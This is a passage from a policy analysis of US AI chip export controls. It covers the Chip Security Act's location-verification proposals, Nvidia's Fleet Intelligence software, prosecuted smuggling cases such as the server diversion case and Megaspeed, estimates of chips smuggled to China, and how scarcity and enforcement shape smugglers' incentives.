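The permitted mechanisms vary greatly in strength. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, declarations by companies and ping-based signals. The Act may also allow inventory monitoring, although CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one, but Feldgoise would limit the choice to methods that meet all four criteria.

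Rehman also objects to the word "periodic" in the provision for on-site audits. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move chips in or out beforehand, so Rehman wants visits at random or on very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the rules, because the Act lets it choose the mechanism.

The Act's chances now depend on the annual defence bill. Legislators moved to include it in July 2026, along with two other measures on chips for China. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The final approval came from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who had not signalled support before 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal notes that Congress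 has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The combined bill could appear within days. Its wording may differ from the March text, especially on deadlines, which industry has an interest in lengthening.

### Is it feasible?

Chip companies have opposed the Act from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to the House committee about the Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements, Transformer reports. They asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

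Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says the company's staff were more optimistic. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia representatives had worked through the technical questions with him and responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

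Foster is a politician who wants the bill to pass, and his account is one side's memory of a private conversation. It is still credible because Nvidia now sells software for checking chip locations. The software, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

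Nvidia and its trade association may also be answering different questions. Timing the replies of GPUs is clearly possible when their owners cooperate, but no one has tested whether the same check would hold up across millions of chips against owners who want to defeat it.

This dispute could have legal consequences because the March text limits the Commerce Department to "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A company that wanted to avoid pings could argue that they were not feasible on that date and offer audits or inventory records instead. Foster's account and Nvidia's own product would both weaken that argument.

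Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities, and that a chip's location means little without context. The first point does not apply to pings, because the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the building. The second is right, since pings cannot detect a barred company using a GPU remotely.

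### Backdoors and trust

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a tracking system could make AI chips less secure. A chip's secure enclave is meant to protect data from everything outside it, including the rest of the computer. Dalton worries that a ping system would open a network path into the enclave and so defeat its purpose. Attackers could also target the landmarks by flooding them with traffic or interfering with the ping delays.

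In a ping system, ordinary software on the host computer can pass the random number to the enclave and the signature back out, much as it can already pass on an attestation report, so the enclave does not need its own network connection. But any firmware change can introduce a flaw, and the one needed for pings would go to a large part of the world's accelerators.

The attacks on landmarks that Dalton describes would do limited damage. Flooding a landmark delays or blocks replies, which gives investigators more false leads, but it cannot make a chip appear closer than it is. This holds only if the verifier treats delay as an upper limit on distance. A system that estimated the most likely position from typical delays would be easier to mislead. Someone who took over a landmark could do more harm by falsely clearing chips or mapping customers' data centres.

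"Backdoor" often means something else, a hidden control that would let a government switch off a chip. After the bill appeared, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features.

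That claim overstates the provision it quotes. The Act may not be construed as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Commerce Department therefore could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the Act would not stop a company from adding one or Congress from requiring one in a later law. The supporters have a stronger case about pings themselves, which only measure distance and don't need to stop a chip from working.

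CAIS Action Fund, a supporter, notes that the Act accepts on-site audits, so isolated military or research clusters could stay offline. It adds that companies, not the government, would do the checking. That should reassure some foreign buyers, although the results would presumably reach BIS whenever a chip appeared to have moved. Over time the checks would give American companies, and perhaps American officials, a good idea of how many accelerators each foreign customer has and roughly where they are.

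Whether buyers would accept location checks depends partly on their alternatives. Transformer describes the fear that mandatory tracking could push foreign governments towards Huawei, though Chinese accelerators were far behind in quality and scale when that piece was written. IAPS predicts, by contrast, that reliable checks could help trade because the United States would have less need for export bans covering whole countries. Both effects are possible in Malaysia, for example. The November 2026 rule requires licences for most advanced chips going there, and a buyer might prefer a location check to a long wait for a licence, or might resent having to accept both.

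### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor GPU performance across several sites. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. When Nvidia announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026, it presented the same software as a way to combat smuggling. Bloomberg's reporters saw this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

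Nvidia says customers can use the software to answer BIS audits. Martin reports that it is free, so the main burdens on a neocloud are installing it and giving up information. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. It has given no date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

This trial already covers 100,000 GPUs, far more than the demonstration on H100s. That is still a small part of the market, since Nvidia reportedly had seven times as many unsold H200s at the end of 2025. The announcement applies only to neoclouds, not to other foreign buyers such as telecoms companies, universities and manufacturers that run their own servers. A shell company that intends to send its GPUs to China could avoid the requirement by claiming to be one of these other buyers.

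Fleet Intelligence also differs from the system CSET recommends. Nvidia supplies it and the customer runs it, and both profit from the sale, so neither is likely to look as hard for missing chips as an independent operator would. The records are useful to BIS only if they show which chips the customer bought as well as which ones are reporting. Nvidia can use its sales records to make that comparison for its direct customers, but it may know much less about GPUs that reached a neocloud through a distributor.

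Nvidia can enforce the requirement without a new law by refusing to supply any neocloud that won't install the software. This threat is stronger when accelerators are scarce, because the neocloud might wait months for GPUs from another supplier, while Nvidia has other buyers waiting. To the extent that AI's demand for leading-edge wafers causes the scarcity, it makes private enforcement easier.

### What AI's share of output changes

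The Act covers chips by their export classification, so companies would have to comply whether AI took 10% or 86% of leading-edge output. Compliance is simpler because few companies design accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. If the rules make designers responsible for knowing where their chips are, BIS will deal mainly with a few large American companies. If the duty passes to each new owner, BIS will also have to deal with every distributor and reseller, and having few designers will not help.

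The landmark network's cost per chip falls as output grows, because the number of landmarks depends on where data centres are, not on how many accelerators they contain. A network of 500 landmarks at $12.5 million a year would cost $12.50 per chip if it covered 1 million accelerators and about $4 if it covered 3 million. Either sum is negligible next to a chip price of perhaps $30,000. A higher AI share can lower the cost per chip by raising the number of accelerators, but growth in total wafer output at a constant AI share would do the same.

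More accelerators would add little to the landmarks' work. If 100 landmarks split daily checks of 3 million chips equally, each would send about one ping every three seconds. Investigators would have more to do. In the earlier example, 3 million accelerators produced 60,000 innocent failures to respond, and 6 million would produce 120,000. Investigating customers as a whole rather than individual chips would shorten the list, but the number of customers is growing too. If BIS had the staff to visit 500 sites a year, doubling the number of accelerators and the sites that hold them would halve the fraction it could visit, even if every ping worked perfectly.

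## Where have controlled chips been lost, and would factory data have caught them?

In the largest diversion cases that came to light in 2025 and 2026, unauthorised parties obtained accelerators after a sale that looked lawful on paper. Most of the chips went missing in South-East Asia, after delivery to a company that claimed to be the final user. Smugglers obtained others before the chips had left the United States. Perfect knowledge of factory output would not have exposed any of these cases by itself, because nothing irregular happened at the factory. It would have given investigators a total to check against and, if each chip had a recorded identity, a list of chips to look for.

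In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, getting them past customs, moving them out of port, and sending them on through a third country. All four happen after the chips have left the packaging plant.

### Servers worth $2.5 billion

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send the company's servers, which contained Nvidia GPUs, to China. Prosecutors have not named the company, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

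The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the route. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and then delivered them to a company elsewhere in South-East Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and filed false documents naming itself as the final user. A logistics firm then repacked servers to conceal them and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

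Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia B200s. At the same average price, the $510 million would be about 16,000 chips.

TSMC had sold the dies to Nvidia, Nvidia had sold the GPUs to the server maker, and the server maker had sold the servers to the South-East Asian company. The chips were lost only after the third sale. When the server maker's auditors visited in August 2025, they found thousands of non-working replicas where the servers should have been. Prosecutors say that the conspirators used some of the same replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras filmed this.

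The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, is awaiting trial, and the Taiwan manager is a fugitive. The allegations against both remain unproven.

Factory data would not have revealed the diversion, because Nvidia's output, its sales to the server maker and the server maker's deliveries could all have matched exactly. The size of the orders was a better clue. Epoch quotes the prosecutors' claim that the buyer could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying, so comparing its orders with its data-centre space and power supply should have raised questions. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

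A registry of chip identities could have helped at the August audit if the auditors had asked each GPU for a signed reply, since a replica has no working GPU to produce one. Labels are much weaker evidence. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. This method was public knowledge eight months before the audit.

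### Operation Gatekeeper

Chips can also be diverted without a foreign buyer appearing in the manufacturer's records. In the Department of Justice's Operation Gatekeeper case, Alan Hao Hsu and a Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

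The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes a network that bought GPUs through front purchasers and held them in American warehouses before export, so the chips left authorised hands inside the United States. Prosecutors have also charged the chief executive of a Virginia IT company and the owner of a New York technology company with conspiracy.

The $160 million in the charges is a poor guide to how many chips China received. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 5,300 GPUs, but Epoch counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea deal. According to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025), the authorities seized $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, and the scheme received another $50 million in transfers from China.

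A perfect factory count would again have shown nothing wrong, because Nvidia made the GPUs and sold them within the United States, where no export licence was needed. Even a registry of buyers could have listed the front purchaser correctly on the day of the sale. The payments from China were better evidence, but a foundry has no reason to see them.

### Megaspeed

Investigators have not established how many chips were lost through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In a September 2026 study, C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks using public records, put the company's imports between 2022 and 2025 at $4.6 billion. The study cites news reports that describe Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia.

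The official investigation began in 2024. According to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, federal agents visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on a list of customers it would not supply. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

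The strongest evidence that chips are missing is a Bloomberg comparison, which Epoch quotes. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. Some could have been in unopened boxes, at sites Nvidia had not catalogued, or with lawful buyers. Epoch therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China.

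Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, according to Bloomberg findings reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. At the average value of Megaspeed's earlier imports, $787 million would be about 23,000 GPUs. Either old orders were still arriving or other suppliers were filling new ones. Nvidia could refuse to sell to Megaspeed, but it had less control over companies that had already bought its GPUs.

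On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the server case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen accused of arranging shipments on behalf of Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, adds that Shao allegedly financed server purchases and used other companies as a front. Shao is a fugitive. The new indictment charges three people but not Megaspeed, and both Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

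Factory data would not have shown where Megaspeed's GPUs went, but a total for each buyer would have revealed the gap. Bloomberg had to assemble that total from imports, and someone still had to visit the data centres to get the figure of 86,000.

Asking more about the buyer, Megaspeed, might have prevented the sales. C4ADS found that the company had a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Nvidia had no serious concerns about Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure when it reviewed the company as a customer, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

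### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). The committee also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

Huang blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia knows how many GPUs it orders, receives and sells, so it knows its factory output better than any regulator does. Huang said Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes.

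The admission was limited. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China. Huang denied lying and said, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China". The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

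The committee's chair, Tim Scott, was also concerned about remote access to chips that never move. He listed it alongside smuggling and third-country intermediaries in his opening statement, published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). A factory count would miss remote use, as location checks do.

### The three pathways in the C4ADS study

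C4ADS used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to look for restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. It studied Megaspeed's ownership, university purchases and shipments through neighbouring countries.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and defence industries. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) also reported purchases by universities under US restrictions.

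C4ADS also found 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 GPUs. The two routes together account for roughly 500 chips, about 0.1% of Epoch's estimate for total smuggling in 2024 and 2025.

C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips explicitly named in documents and its university records cover about six months. The study is better evidence that these routes exist than of how many chips move through them.

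Factory records would not have flagged any of these purchases, but they could have helped once investigators found a chip. If a registry held the identity and first buyer of every accelerator, investigators who found a GPU in a Chinese university could trace it to the distributor that first received it. The TSMC die that TechInsights found in a Huawei accelerator was traced to Sophgo in much the same way.

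### Estimating the total

Known smuggling cases give only a rough minimum. Tavenner counts more than ten schemes revealed by indictments and journalism. Allen notes that The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in 2024, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, each used simulations to estimate what these reports miss.

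Epoch's list of alleged diversions contains about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100e is its peak speed at low-precision arithmetic divided by an H100's, so a newer GPU counts for more than one. The server case and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the H100e.

Epoch then reduces the total for chips that may not have reached China and for reports that may be wrong, and raises it for smuggling that nobody has detected. The calculation is roughly:

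smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ share of smuggling detected.

Epoch assumes that between half and all of the hardware in the server case reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs. Taking the middle of each range and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch's central guess is that 80% of the reporting is accurate, which leaves about 150,000. It also guesses that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, which raises the total to about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000.

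The estimate depends most on the detection rate. If 10% of smuggling had been detected, the same calculation would give about 1.5 million H100e, compared with about 190,000 at 80%. Those totals are close to the ends of Epoch's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch based its central guess for the detection rate partly on estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud are detected. It is unclear how well either resembles chip smuggling, where one successful investigation can uncover years of earlier shipments.

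Epoch's second estimate multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass vendors. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. If vendors handle 82% of the trade, the total is about 145,000. Epoch's full version of this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined.

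Epoch combines the two methods into an estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. The agreement between the methods only modestly supports the estimate, because some cases appear in both.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies abroad, buy large quantities and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which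 implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the sellers' claims were probably unreliable.

Tavenner cites "one estimate" that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That estimate is probably from Epoch, whose median is 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. Its median for the two years together is 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The combined median is higher than the sum of the yearly medians, 449,000, because medians of lopsided distributions don't generally add.

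Epoch reports a similar figure from ChinaTalk's analyst, 452,000 H100e, but this measures computing power, not the number of chips. Epoch's equivalent figure is 663,000 H100e. The ChinaTalk, CNAS and Epoch estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and the CNAS model strongly influenced Epoch's work on resale.

The latest indictment may also affect Epoch's total. In April 2026 Epoch counted both Megaspeed and the buyer in the server case because it thought they were different companies with different suppliers. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, Epoch counted them twice. Removing all of Megaspeed's chips would lower the rough diversion estimate by about 30%, much less than the uncertainty about detection.

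### What a factory total adds

The smugglers in these cases got ordinary Nvidia products through buyers who lied about where the products would go, so they did not need to disguise accelerators as phone processors. An increase in AI's share of 3 nm wafers from 60% to 86% would not have made those lies easier to spot.

| Case | Amount | Where the chips left authorised hands | Status, December 2026 | Would a factory total have revealed it? |
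|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server case | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | Warehouse of a South-East Asian buyer | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives | No |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Front purchasers in the United States | Guilty pleas from Hsu and Hao Global | No |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for | After import by a cloud company | Criminal investigation; the company denies wrongdoing | No, though a total for the buyer would have shown a gap |

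A factory total could in principle reveal missing chips by subtraction:

chips not located = chips made − chips scrapped − chips confirmed in place.

Perfect factory data would supply the first term on the right and part of the second, but the last term requires a worldwide census. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of global AI computing power, which implies a global total of about 22 million H100e. If inspectors had confirmed the location of 90% of that total, 2.2 million H100e would remain unconfirmed. Smuggled chips would be only about 30% of that remainder, even if it included all of them.

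The same subtraction works far better for a single customer, as the 37% gap at Megaspeed shows. CNAS suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would connect factory records to current owners. Smugglers could file false notices, just as the buyer in the server case allegedly filed false end-user documents, but even a false notice would give BIS a named company to question about a specific number of chips.

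Even when it doesn't catch a smuggler, factory data puts an upper limit on how many chips of each model could have gone to China and helps researchers estimate when they went. Epoch already spreads its 2024 smuggling estimate across the year using H100 output from one quarter earlier. It is reasonable to assume that smuggling follows production, but an estimate built on that assumption cannot test it.

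### What BIS can follow up

BIS has little money to investigate these gaps. According to CNAS, its budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House requested $313 million for 2026. Based on the Commerce Department's budget submission, CNAS puts the part for enforcing export controls at about $55 million, which has to cover every controlled product, including goods bound for Russia. Enforcement funding had fallen in real terms while BIS's responsibilities grew.

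Prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks, about nine times that $55 million enforcement budget. By Epoch's median estimate, 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, so the budget comes to less than $200 per smuggled chip. If each investigator cost $250,000 a year, including travel and support, the budget would pay for 220 people. Each would have almost 1,300 smuggled chips to find, as well as every other kind of export violation.

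Overseas visits can help, but they take time and do not always settle a case. The charges against Shao came about 18 months after federal agents visited Megaspeed, and in the server case the conspirators allegedly had time to prepare for the inspection.

Investigators can also track shipments directly. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. The devices show where a shipment goes after it leaves the factory, but only if investigators already suspect the buyer. Transformer says BIS's limited resources have made cracking down on smuggling "almost impossible". The guilty pleas suggest that this is too strong, at least for large networks, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that disrupting such networks is more realistic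 than stopping every shipment.

Paying whistleblowers might be a cheaper way to get leads. CNAS recommends a programme modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants a share of the penalties and has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. A worker in the South-East Asian buyer's warehouse could have reported that the servers were leaving, which neither TSMC's production records nor Nvidia's would have shown.

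## Does scarcity give buyers more reason to evade controls?

Buyers in China have more reason to evade controls than they did a year ago. In late November 2026, traders there were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 GPUs, five or six times its US price. But most of that gap comes from export controls and China's own import limits, and little of it from the shortage at TSMC. A high price also doesn't prove that smuggling has grown, because smuggled chips cost more when smuggling becomes harder.

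### The smuggler's calculation

A smuggler's expected gain on one server is (P − C) − s − q × F, where P − C is the resale premium (the barred buyer's price minus the lawful one), s is the moving cost, q is the chance of getting caught and F is the loss that follows. Moving costs include false paperwork, storage and repacking, and can include taking servers apart. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used thousands of chips smuggled into China in dismantled servers, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia called this "far-fetched".

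If customs officers seize a server before the buyer has paid, the smuggler also loses the sale. F then includes P, as well as fines, legal costs and the amount the smuggler would pay to avoid prison.

Suppose a B300 server costs $0.6 million to buy lawfully and $0.1 million to smuggle, and that the penalties for getting caught are as bad for the smuggler as losing $2 million. The two resale prices below are close to what traders quoted in June and late November 2026. The smuggling cost, penalties and chances of getting caught are invented.

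| Resale price | Expected gain if 10% are caught | If 30% are caught | If 50% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | $0.18 million | −$0.46 million | −$1.10 million |
| $3.4 million | $2.16 million | $1.08 million | $0 |

At the June price, raising the chance of getting caught from 10% to 30% would have turned a smuggler's expected profit into a loss. At the November price, a smuggler facing a 30% chance would expect to make six times as much as one facing 10% in June. Investigators would have to catch half of the servers to remove the profit, compared with about one in six in June.

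These figures assume that investigators always arrive in time to stop the sale. In the server case and Operation Gatekeeper, much of the hardware was already gone when prosecutors brought charges. If the buyer has already paid, the smuggler loses only the $2 million in penalties. At the November price, smuggling would be profitable even if every smuggler were eventually caught.

But stricter checks can also raise the price. Competing smugglers will undercut each other until the price just covers their costs and risks. With the same invented figures, that price is $1.0 million if 10% get caught, about $1.9 million if 30% do and $3.4 million if half do. A price of $3.4 million by itself could therefore mean either that buyers have become more desperate and smuggling is booming, or that enforcement is working and few servers are getting through.

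### Prices in China

The resale premium in China seems to have been small until the end of 2025. Several Chinese chip traders told the Financial Times in June 2026 that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan, or $0.6 million at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar (relayed by TechNews in *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍*, 2026). That starting price is roughly the current US price implied by *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), which reports a price of $3.4 million in China and a markup of five to six times.

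*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article in AsiaOne, reports that by the end of October sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. Early in November, Downing (2026) gave a figure of $2.8 million in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

| Date | Price quoted in China | Approximate US dollars | Multiple of a $0.6 million US price | Source |
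|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1 | TechNews |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan | $1.2 million | 2 | TechNews |
| End of October 2026 | more than 20 million yuan | $3.0 million | 5 | AsiaOne |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | 4.7 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | $3.4 million | 5.7 | Ferreira |

Purchases by Chinese universities fit this pattern. The restricted chips that C4ADS found them buying up to January 2026 cost about $30,000 each, close to an ordinary price. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US restrictions, listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The listing does not show whether the cards arrived or where they came from.

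Most of the other figures are asking prices, some from a single unnamed person, and buyers may have paid less. By the end of October, sellers wanted over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is 750,000 yuan per GPU, 70% more than the university's price. The server's processors, memory and networking equipment explain part of the gap, but it still shows how rough these figures are. Even an error of that size would not hide a fivefold rise.

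Data from 2025 fit poorly with the argument that scarcity drives evasion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took about 280,000 chips to China that year, more than in 2024, although the resale premium was small by the end of the year. Smuggled chips were probably cheap because they were plentiful. Epoch's estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot show whether the high prices of 2026 have attracted more smuggling or resulted from less of it.

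### The part played by the 3 nm shortage

Prices in China rose as TSMC's N3 lines filled up, but enforcement and access restrictions also tightened in the same months. US prosecutors charged the defendants in the server case in March 2026. In June, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) linked that month's prices to the crackdown and a customs freeze. Nvidia restricted its overseas cloud customers early in November, and BIS restricted remote access two weeks later.

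The B300 is also a poor test of the N3 shortage because Nvidia makes Blackwell GPUs on 4 nm variants. The shortage could still affect its price indirectly, because TSMC has been converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers, and companies that cannot get Rubin GPUs may buy Blackwell ones instead. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues found that the price of renting GPUs on demand was still rising, even for Hopper chips almost two generations old. They contacted every neocloud they knew and could not find even a small cluster to rent.

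A shortage of that kind raises prices for buyers everywhere, so it widens the smuggler's margin only if something, such as a contract with Nvidia, stops the smuggler from reselling to lawful buyers at the higher price.

The gap between Chinese and US prices is therefore a better measure of what the controls add. By Ferreira's figures, a buyer in China pays $3.4 million for a server, which is $2.7 million to $2.8 million more than a buyer in the United States would pay. The shortage might explain part of that gap if Ferreira's US price is Nvidia's list price and American buyers pay extra to avoid the queue. But it could explain the whole gap only if American buyers were paying five times the list price, and nothing in the rental market suggests that.

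In the clearest case, the H200's price in mainland China tripled while about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting import approval from Beijing, so manufacturing capacity was not the constraint.

The AI boom increases demand for chips in China as well as elsewhere. American buyers can bid wafers away from phone makers, which raises AI's share of leading-edge output. Barred buyers can only bid against one another for the chips that get through. The same demand may therefore raise both AI's share and the premium Chinese buyers pay, without either causing the other.

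### When sellers can choose their customers

A shortage also makes it cheaper for sellers to turn customers away. Refusing a suspicious buyer costs Nvidia the whole profit on the sale if it has unsold servers, but almost nothing if another company is waiting to buy the same server.

Nvidia has recently used this power. In early November 2026, it told overseas cloud providers that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). One industry response was "It will definitely hurt business". At the end of the month, Nvidia also required foreign neoclouds to run its location software. It is looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer who will report to Jensen Huang and the board (IANS, 2026, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*).

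But AI chips were already scarce in 2024 and 2025, when the four main designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. During those years the server maker's South-East Asian customer bought $2.5 billion of servers, and Nvidia saw no serious problem with Megaspeed. Nvidia tightened its terms in November 2026 under pressure from Congress, BIS and a criminal investigation. Because chips were scarce, Nvidia would have lost little money by refusing sales earlier, but it lacked a strong enough reason to do so.

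Scarcity gives resellers further down the supply chain more reason to evade controls. Nvidia earns the lawful price whoever buys the server, but a reseller with ten B300 servers could make more than $25 million by sending them to China at the November price. A shortage also makes dishonest buyers harder to recognise. BIS tells foundries to be wary of a customer that seems to be paying too much, but this warning sign is less useful when honest customers are overpaying too.

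Nvidia's ability to choose its customers therefore helps most with direct sales to large companies. To use it against diversion by resellers, Nvidia would have to make them disclose each final buyer, and cut off any reseller that lies.

### Lawful sales of the H200

Lawful sales should reduce the smuggling of H200s, since a company that can buy one with a licence will not pay much more for a smuggled one. BIS has reviewed Chinese orders case by case since January 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the conditions. An applicant must certify that the exports will not materially delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from US users, and that shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent US shipments. The buyer must disclose remote users and cannot freely resell the chips. Each chip must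 also pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

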